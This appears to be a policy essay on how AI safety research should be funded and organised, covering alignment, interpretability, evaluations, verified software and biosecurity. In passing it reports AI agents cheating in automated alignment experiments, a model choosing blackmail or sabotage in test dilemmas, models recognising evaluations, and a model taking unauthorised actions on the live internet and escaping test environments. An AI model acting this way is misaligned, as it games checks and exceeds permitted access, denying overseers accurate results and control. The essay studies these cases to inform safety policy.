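Engineers usually learn from failures, but they can't do this with an AI system that might take control away from people, because nobody can safely give it the chance and watch what it does. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that researchers have to rely on indirect measures instead, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much these measures reveal about the real system, and a wrong judgement could be impossible to correct. Some problems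 other than alignment also have to be solved before a failure happens. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect new weapons of mass destruction, and defences against them would have to exist before the weapons spread.

The most serious objection is that alignment may have no solution. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes that position in its title and calls for scrutiny of the field's opportunity costs. If the problem is unsolvable, the money spent on alignment research would do more good elsewhere, perhaps in enforcing a ban. Computability theory gives the objection some support, because no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it will ever do harm. But a developer needs an answer for only one program, and can choose to build one that is easier to check.

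Research would also be valuable if the pessimists were right. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that research could produce evidence that people cannot build superintelligence safely. A government would need strong evidence of that before it gave up superintelligence for good.

It is easier to agree that alignment is not sufficient. One reason to have laws as well is that even a perfect alignment method would not stop a careless company from ignoring it, or a ruler from using obedient AI in a coup.

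### Who would pay

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) calls reducing such risks a global public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they pay for it. Suppose a safety method costs $100 million to develop and prevents $10 billion of harm on average, but only $50 million of that harm would fall on the company that could develop it. Developing the method would benefit society by a hundred times its cost but leave the company $50 million worse off.

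However, AI companies already pay for a lot of alignment research, because customers do not want models that lie or ignore instructions. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it had such faults. Carlsmith adds that businesses in many fields will want to check the work of AI systems, so developers can make money by finding ways to do this.

These incentives work for faults that customers notice. If a fault appears only once a system is powerful enough to act on it, the company loses no sales until it is too late. Carlsmith also worries that commercial checking methods may not arrive in time if the transition is fast. Markets will therefore probably fund much of the work on everyday misbehaviour, and the case for outside money is strongest for faults that today's customers never see.

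### Protective technology before dangerous technology

Bostrom's 2002 paper also introduced differential technological development, the idea that people should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. He thought someone would nearly always get around a ban on a commercially valuable technology, but people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive, for example by developing vaccines and sensors before new biological weapons spread. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, later examined where such a policy is likely to work. One difficulty is that a market rewards whatever sells. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) recasts the alignment problem as one of aligning a liberal society's institutions, including the market, with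 the principle of differential technological development.

People can follow the principle only if they know which technologies protect them. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up, because it could help against other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Many people who now appeal to the principle want to slow the development of superintelligence.

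The principle is hardest to apply to research that makes models both safer and more capable. Researchers often defend such work by saying that it helps safety more than capabilities. Nate Soares of MIRI rejects that defence in *A note about differential technological development*. He imagines that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work. Many people can do 900 of them in parallel, but the other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years. If general AI is 26 years away, a breakthrough that completes all 900 parallel person-years but brings general AI two years closer is a disaster, because it leaves only 24 years for the four projects.

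A piece of research helps only if it brings the last necessary safety result forward by more months than it brings dangerous AI forward. Research that does not speed up the slowest part of the safety work does not bring that result forward at all, however impressive its findings. Better protection against the theft of models passes this test if it brings the result forward at all, because it hardly makes models more capable. Methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors are a harder case. Some researchers see them as the main route to alignment, but according to one of the replies to Soares, they can also improve capabilities.

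Nobody can measure *a* or *c* well, and researchers usually want their own work to pass, so funders should get the estimate from someone other than the researchers.

### Stages that money cannot shorten

Suppose a safety method requires six stages of research, each of which takes four months and depends on the results of the one before. The project takes 24 months however many people a funder hires. If the transition comes in 18 months, the method arrives six months late. AI that doubled the speed of research would cut the project to 12 months, provided people could trust its results.

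| Conditions | Months the research takes | Months available |
|---|---|---|
| People only, however many | 24 | 18 |
| AI doubles the speed from the start | 12 | 18 |
| AI doubles the speed after 14 months | 19 | 18 |
| AI doubles the speed, but people take two months to check each stage | 24 | 18 |
| AI doubles the speed of safety and capabilities research alike | 12 | 9 |

AI help with safety research is enough only if it arrives early, people can check it quickly, and it speeds up that research more than it speeds up the transition.

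In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, explains why adding researchers cannot remove the need to do some steps in sequence. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. AI researchers would be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know, but some experiments would still have to wait for earlier ones.

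Trammell writes mainly about AI progress in general, and his argument partly undermines the third premise. If capabilities research also consists of stages that nobody can skip, the transition will come later and leave more time for safety work. The outcome depends on which kind of research has the longer chain of stages, and hardly anyone has tried to measure that.

Another objection is that the chains of research steps may be short. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord accepted that deep research might need a long series of steps, but he was least sure about this factor. The examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most. Engineering can also absorb many people at once, as it does in wartime. Two years of sequential work mattered little when Ord expected general AI to be decades away, but it matters much more now that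 OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher in about 15 months.

### Early work and late work

The fourth premise, that useful work is possible now, faces an objection that Ord called nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on a distant risk may find that she chose the wrong risk or approach, or that others would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

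Some kinds of work are more valuable early. A field can change direction more easily before it has thousands of specialists, and new skills are useful for longer if people learn them sooner. Ord thought an hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. He therefore recommended a decade of choosing directions, building skills and recruiting, with more research on specific risks in the decades after that. At the time, the median expert in one survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Ord's first decade is over, so by his reasoning research on specific risks should now get a larger share of the effort, and a still larger share if general AI comes sooner than the surveyed experts expected.

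Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that uncertainty about when general AI would arrive was a reason to do some specific research early. If AI came late, many people would have worked on safety by then, and one more researcher in 2015 would make little difference. If it came soon, only the few people already working on safety could help.

To compare the two cases, he assumed that each doubling of total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success. This is reasonable when nobody knows whether a problem needs ten years of work or ten thousand. One extra unit of work then matters in inverse proportion to the total. The value of work aimed at early arrival, divided by the value of work aimed at late arrival, is

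*p*(soon)/*p*(late) × *n*(soon)/*n*(late) × *r*(late)/*r*(soon)

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant present work would be, and *r* is the total effort people will have made by the time AI arrives. "Soon" meant within 20 years and "late" meant the 50 years after that. The median estimates from Cotton-Barratt's colleagues at Oxford were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival, even though they thought early arrival much less likely.

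A second model, in which work done now attracts more work later, gave 0.66, which favours preparing for late arrival. The inputs were also very uncertain. Five people's estimates of the ratio of total effort ran from 1.4 to 30, enough to move the first result from about 0.5 to about 10. The formula is more useful than either answer because readers can put in their own numbers. For example, someone who now thinks the two cases are equally likely and changes no other input gets 15 instead of 3.3. The other inputs have surely changed too, since far more people work on AI safety than in 2015. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a later model from the Center on Long-Term Risk, also concludes that funders should probably spend more now.

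Starting research early leaves more time to build on the results, but waiting lets researchers study the real systems. In 2014 nobody could examine how a language model deceives its users, because no model was good enough to deceive them. Researchers can now run such an experiment in an afternoon, so nearsightedness is a much weaker objection than it was. It still applies to work on the quirks of a particular model, which the next model may not share, but it hardly applies to general questions, such as how to combine several doubtful pieces of evidence about whether a model is safe.

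Researchers can now see the real systems, but they still disagree about what the research must achieve. In October 2026 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. In Conitzer (2026), *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, he recalls that the suggestions ranged from fixing security flaws to ensuring that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members were imagining different outcomes: a better version of today's AI, AI that runs factories, or AI that thinks in concepts people cannot follow. Although the early stage has passed, Ord's advice to work out the right direction early is therefore still useful.

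### Leaving the research to AI

Some researchers want AI systems to do most of the safety research. People would first confirm that today's agents are not secretly pursuing goals of their own. They would then use those agents to work out how to align a slightly more capable generation, which would help align the next, and so on.

Carlsmith gives a good argument for first building an AI system that safely does alignment research as well as the top human experts. Such a system should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. If people could eventually build an aligned superintelligence without AI help, they could build the research system first and finish faster with its help. The argument does not show that they would have enough time to do either.

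Early experiments are encouraging. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. The training is scored by how much of the gap it closes between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week. Nine copies of Claude then closed 97% in five days, for about $18,000. In the study's technical account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that a shortage of human researchers is what limits alignment progress, so cheap AI researchers could matter a great deal.

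The best method scored 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. It produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to give that answer and ignore its teacher.

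In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to reduce, including deception and flattery. They also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise about 150 methods for each fault, while the researchers could not test their ideas.

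In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an alignment test, while the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. This is close to what the plan requires of each generation, though the test covered only the ten faults. A monitor detected cheating in 2.4% of the study's 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance.

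Both studies gave the agents a score to improve, but much alignment research has no such score. Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone. They are especially worried about how researchers combine evidence. Suppose the chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals starts at 50%, and ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely if the model is honest. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one study, which would leave the chance at 33%.

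Human researchers make this mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' errors to be harder to find. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, so ten of them may all miss the same flaw. Training on human approval also removes only the errors that reviewers notice. And agents can make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as giving a test file a name that lets the model recognise the test. Dividing a hard question into parts that people can check would help, but some parts would still need expert judgement, and nobody has a good way to combine the answers when the parts share assumptions.

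Undetected errors also accumulate when each stage builds on the last. If each of the six stages in the earlier example had a 10% chance of an undetected error, the chance that all six were sound would be 53%.

Conitzer thinks fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms", because building the automated researcher would be the last alignment work people did. If they got it wrong, they might not understand the later research well enough to notice. He compares their position to that of a dog asked whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

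Carlsmith's answer is to begin with research that experiments or mathematical proofs can check. Agents would do much of this research, including work on better ways to check other research. This is the most promising version of the plan, but people must first develop good checks, which is a reason to fund that work now. The plan may also be too slow. Chen and colleagues trained each model for about 30 minutes, but some dangerous faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. They worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities. An agent with goals of its own could also sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas.

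### What research and law need from each other

*Pacing the Frontier* asks for both technical and governance tools, and each kind depends on the other. For example, a law that capped the risk from a new model at 1% would need a trustworthy estimate of that risk. In the example of the ten studies, the same evidence implies a risk of 0.1% or 33%, depending on whether the studies share an assumption. The model would be well under the cap by one estimate and far over it by the other, and officials could not tell from the law which estimate was right.

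Research may in turn need time that only rules can secure. The six-stage project finishes six months too late if people do all the work themselves. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by about four months. If the delay grew in proportion to the waiting period, a wait of about 90 days, the longest initial wait Amodei proposes, would gain the missing six months. Carlsmith thinks extra time would remain extremely valuable even if AI did most of the research, because rushing that work while capabilities were improving at top speed would be dangerous.

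Legislators can act before the research is finished, because some rules work without a test for alignment. Officials can enforce a waiting period or a duty to report incidents while researchers develop the tests that an approval law would need. If the tests were still unreliable when the waiting period ended, legislators would have to extend it or accept a risk that nobody could measure.

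## Which research programmes, and who would run them

Legislators would learn more about the risk from a model if safety tests were better, but better tests would not make the model behave well. Researchers also have to align models, write software that even a very capable attacker cannot break into, and help society withstand the attacks that succeed. These four programmes need different staff, computers and access to secrets, so no single institution suits them all.

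### Alignment and interpretability

A developer can train a model on only some of the situations it will meet, and nobody can yet reliably predict whether the model will behave as well in the others.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training for this at Anthropic. They put an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, into fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It took the unethical option 22% of the time on average. They then trained copies of the model on different material and repeated the tests.

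| Training material | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the model also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of these explained dilemmas | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which the model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model only makes a recommendation, so they resemble the tests much less than the other material does. Yet training on them worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why),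 misbehaviour rose to 19%.

Training on cases that resemble the test can even be harmful, because it removes the symptom that would have warned the developer. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly this way. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they studied AI agents that reduce known faults. Improvements carried over to new tests when the agents worked on several tests at once, but not when they worked on only one.

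The documents a model is trained on before its alignment training also matter. In another of Kutasov's experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents of this kind.

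In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less encouraging, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some training carries over much further than other training, but not that any of it carries over far enough. They worked mostly with older and smaller models, and they say their audits cannot rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action in some untested situation. They also do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Lindsey gives a general judgement rather than a measurement, but he wrote later and about more capable models, so his view is probably the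 better guide to how much a developer can rely on such training today.

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a model, which would help if training fails in ways that the model's behaviour does not reveal. The need for this research is growing because developers now monitor models largely by reading their written reasoning, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing any.

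One method, the Jacobian lens, translates the numbers inside a model into words. A model processes text in layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. The lens estimates how a small change to the numbers in a middle layer would affect the words the model goes on to produce, averages this over many passages, and uses the result to make the translation. If a user asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the lens might show "France" in a middle layer even though the model writes only "Paris". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe preliminary results from a version that discards the noisiest data and shows such intermediate steps more reliably. The lens produces only a list of concepts, so an investigator who saw the word "hide" would still have to work out whether it reflected a plan to hide something, and what, or only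 a reference to a children's game.

Interpretability researchers once hoped to understand all of a model's mechanisms. Anthropic's team has moved towards problems it can help with in the next 18 months, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers should check their methods against practical tasks, and gives an example in which a simple technique worked better than complex ones. This shift makes the field more useful to developers now, but a regulator should not expect a full account of why a model is safe any time soon.

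### Tests of dangerous capability and automated research

Suppose evaluators give a model 300 chances to misbehave and it never does. They can be 95% confident, by a statistical rule of thumb, that the true rate is below 3/300, or 1%. But a model with a 1% rate would still misbehave 10,000 times in a million tasks.

The result is weaker still if the model can tell that it is being tested. If it recognised 240 of the 300 tests and behaved well because of that, only the other 60 are evidence of how it behaves outside testing, and the limit rises from 1% to about 5%. The evaluators usually cannot tell which 60 those are. Adding more tests of the same sort helps very little if the model recognises most of them too. This is less of a problem for capability tests, where recognition matters only if the model deliberately underperforms.

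Evaluators can make tests more like real work, monitor what models do in actual use, or look inside a model for signs that it has noticed a test. More realistic tests can be dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

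Tests of automated AI research have a different weakness, which is that they become too easy as models improve. An evaluator typically gives a model a research task with a fixed goal, such as making a training program run faster, and scores the result. Once models get nearly full marks, the test can no longer show whether the next one is slightly or enormously better. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this had happened to most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy by February 2026. To decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could easily replace its entry-level researchers, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Employees who use a model every day may notice things that a test misses, but 16 opinions are a weak basis for a decision about catastrophic risk, especially when they all come from the company that wants to use the model. TasteVal should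 stay useful for longer, because it measures how much computing a model needs compared with human experts and so has no maximum score.

The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there is still no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill from George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, is meant to fill part of this gap. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by his office, explains that the bill would make CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation centre, track how well AI systems can develop new models on their own. Federal tests before a model's release would have to measure that ability directly. Evaluators could also ask companies for internal figures, including estimates of how much AI development happens without human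 review and how they made those estimates.

The request for methods is the most valuable part, because a company can get very different percentages from the same records. However, the sponsors describe the reporting as part of testing agreements between government and industry, so a company that disliked the questions might decline to sign an agreement unless another law required it to. The bill would give officials some practice at measuring automated research before Congress decides whether to limit it.

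### Provably secure software

Programmers usually look for security flaws by testing, which cannot show that none are left. Even an eight-byte input has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a computer that tried a million a second would need more than 500,000 years to try them all. In formal verification, somebody writes a mathematical proof that the program behaves in a certain way for every input, and a simple, trusted program checks each step of the proof.

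Formal software verification used to take a great deal of labour. seL4, the core of an operating system, has only about 8,700 lines of code, but its proof took 20 person-years (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026). In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries, pieces of code that many other programs share. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as evidence that verification is now practical for much more of the world's software.

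The method starts from fuzz tests, short programs that feed random data to a library and report any crash. The researchers automatically turned "no crash on the data we tried" into the statement "no crash on any data up to 64 megabytes", and Claude then tried to prove it. If the statement was false, the attempt tended to reveal why. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of flaws that the fuzz tests had missed. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, but the checker catches any mistakes in them, so people only have to read the statements being proved.

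That statement is narrower than the number of libraries suggests. The proofs cover 239 specific entry points to the libraries, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). A program might call the same library another way, run several threads at once or use a different chip. Most servers, for instance, have x86 processors, which are harder to model. The restriction to RISC-V may not last, as *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports what its developers believe is the first published proof to cover the whole run of an ordinary Linux program on x86.

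The proofs also don't show that a library does what it is meant to do. A decompression program that ignored its input and stopped immediately would pass, because it would never crash. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, warn that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to stating the right thing to prove. They describe an AI system that had to formalise a mistaken calculation beginning with 3^*x* = 5. The system declared *x* to be a natural number, and because no natural number satisfies that equation, the false conclusion became provable. In another benchmark, AI-written descriptions of real systems were almost always grammatical but matched the actual code only about 46% of the time. Anthropic's project avoids the worst of these problems by working from compiled programs and existing tests.

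Customers can misunderstand even an honest proof. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) is part of a dispute over flaws in encryption libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified code. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, replied for Cryspen that developers should be precise about which guarantees they offer, and began rewriting the company's documentation accordingly. A regulator would learn very little from the word "verified" without asking what exactly had been proved.

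For the transition, the most useful programs to prove correct are those that guard model weights and keep agents inside their test environments. Proofs would help only with flaws in the code, and software without bugs can still have the wrong settings. In the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, its models reached the internet because somebody had misconfigured a test environment.

### Protection against cyberattack and engineered disease

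Most software will remain unproved for years, so defenders also have to find and fix flaws faster than attackers use them. AI has made the finding much cheaper. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* follows the results of one search through 281 open-source projects, as they stood in May 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found | 23,019 |
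| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 |
| Reports sent to the projects' maintainers | 1,596 |
| Repairs completed | 97 |

The maintainers had completed repairs for about 6% of the reports. Many maintainers are volunteers, and each repair needs someone who understands the code and can check that the change breaks nothing else. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck later counted 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger, with 4,866 more flaws reported to maintainers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the company lowered its totals in November after finding that many of its reports were duplicates, which had inflated the backlog and taken up maintainers' time.

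More money for finding flaws would therefore do less good than money for repairing them. The draft Great American AI Act would support repair by funding grants for the maintainers of widely used open-source software and requiring the largest AI developers to give those maintainers access to models for security work, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

Engineered disease is harder to defend against, because the human body cannot be patched like software. Researchers are working on ways to stop dangerous orders for synthetic DNA and to detect outbreaks early. Many DNA suppliers compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere found that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could get past the screening software. They worked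 with its makers on an update that caught about 97% of the designs most likely to function. They used computer predictions to judge which designs those were, because making the toxins to test them would have been dangerous. Buyers can also still order from suppliers who do not screen.

Laboratories can detect outbreaks early by sequencing the genetic material in sewage and looking for anything spreading unusually fast, including diseases nobody has seen before. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak when one person in 10,000 has caught the disease, instead of one in 100, gives about 20 days' more warning. That is long enough to distribute masks and begin work on a test, provided somebody has stockpiled the masks and has the authority to act. Such a system would be worth having even if AI progress stopped, because natural pandemics spread in the same way.

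### Who could do the work

| Institution | Access to frontier models | Independence from developers | Speed | Ability to keep secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company laboratory | Full | Poor | High | Moderate |
| Government institute | Good while companies cooperate | Fairly good | Medium | Good |
| University with public computing | Mostly downloadable models | Good | Medium | Poor |
| Joint international laboratory | Depends on its founding treaty | Good | Very low at first | Difficult |
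| Prize | Usually none | Good, if the judges are independent | High once the goal is clear | Poor |

Company laboratories have a large practical advantage in alignment research. Kutasov and colleagues could retrain Claude dozens of times, which no outsider can do. Companies can also run automated researchers cheaply. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each AI agent, compared with $150 for a human researcher. But a company decides which results to publish, and a researcher who finds a reason to delay a model has to tell an employer that wants to sell it. Alignment research therefore has to happen inside companies, but people outside them should also judge whether it worked.

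Government institutes are better placed to judge. They can hire people with security clearances, which matters when testing whether a model could help build a weapon, because the right answers are dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers among the US government's strengths, but says the government lacks access to models, evaluation methods and the companies' skilled staff. Governments can get deep access, as the UK institute did when it tested Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards that ordinary customers face. Its experience also shows that government testers can cause incidents too, so they need the same duty to report them.

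Universities can do useful alignment research without frontier models. The agents in Chen's study improved downloadable models, mostly small ones, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey published their code along with a demonstration on a downloadable Chinese model. A doctoral student can therefore test and extend both pieces of work, but can't check whether the results hold for the most capable systems. The draft Great American AI Act would give a permanent legal basis to the National AI Research Resource, which supplies researchers with data and computing power. Giving approved academics access to AI companies' own models would probably help alignment research more than extra chips would.

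A joint international laboratory would let countries share costs and trust one another's results. Its supporters often point to CERN, the European centre for particle physics. But CERN's first accelerator did not start until 1957, four years after its founders signed its convention. A laboratory that took as long would open well after the date OpenAI has set for an automated AI researcher. CERN also has to make its results public, which suits physics better than research on how to make a model far more capable or help it escape. A narrower laboratory could work on things that rivals all want to be public, such as software proofs, disease detection and equipment for checking treaties.

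Prizes work well when judges can easily recognise success. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. In the final in August 2025, the entrants found 54 planted flaws, repaired 43 of them, and discovered 18 that nobody had planted. The winning team received $4 million. A prize for "solving alignment" would fail because the judges could not tell whether anyone had done it. The Great American AI Act draft includes interpretability among its prize subjects, and a prize for that could have a measurable goal. Judges could train hidden aims into some models and reward the team that most reliably identifies those models, though aims that arise by accident may be harder to find.

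### Public money and private spending

CAISI's budget of about $15 million is small even by the standards of other governments. The UK AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year in 2025 and more than 100 technical staff. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees to auditors and large developers and pay technical experts above the normal government scale. If half the $100 million went on computing, the rest would pay 125 people the $400,000 a year that Anthropic offers for entry-level jobs. Congress would still have to appropriate the money in a separate vote, and it often appropriates less than it authorises.

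By comparison, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to the figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). At that rate, they would spend $100 million in about 71 minutes and CAISI's present budget in about 11 minutes. Not all of this money goes on AI, and a regulator does not need to match the industry's spending. But it needs enough computing power and staff to test each new frontier model properly, and a budget fixed until 2029 could be too small if companies release models every few weeks.

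Some people would therefore make companies pay for the research. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A company that spends $10 billion a year on AI research would spend at least $3.3 billion of it on this work, 33 times the sum proposed for CAISI. Lifland and colleagues' suggestion of 25% of computing power, mentioned earlier as a way to slow development, would have a similar effect.

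Voluntary promises of this kind have a poor record. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned the following May and said it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team. A legal requirement would be harder to abandon, but a company could easily meet it with work it wanted to do anyway, such as filters that stop its chatbot from saying embarrassing things. An auditor could check that the company spent the money, but would find it much harder to tell whether the work made a catastrophe less likely. A fixed share would also favour alignment research inside companies over sewage monitoring or software repairs, which may need the money more.

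A levy would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would pay into an independent fund and could not choose the projects. A charge of 0.1% on the four companies' capital spending would raise up to $740 million a year, more than seven times the amount proposed for CAISI. The fund could pay universities, maintainers and health agencies as well as government evaluators. But its income would fall if the companies slowed down, so an agency that depended on the levy would have a financial reason not to slow them. Congress could avoid that by paying the evaluators from general taxation and using the levy only for outside research.
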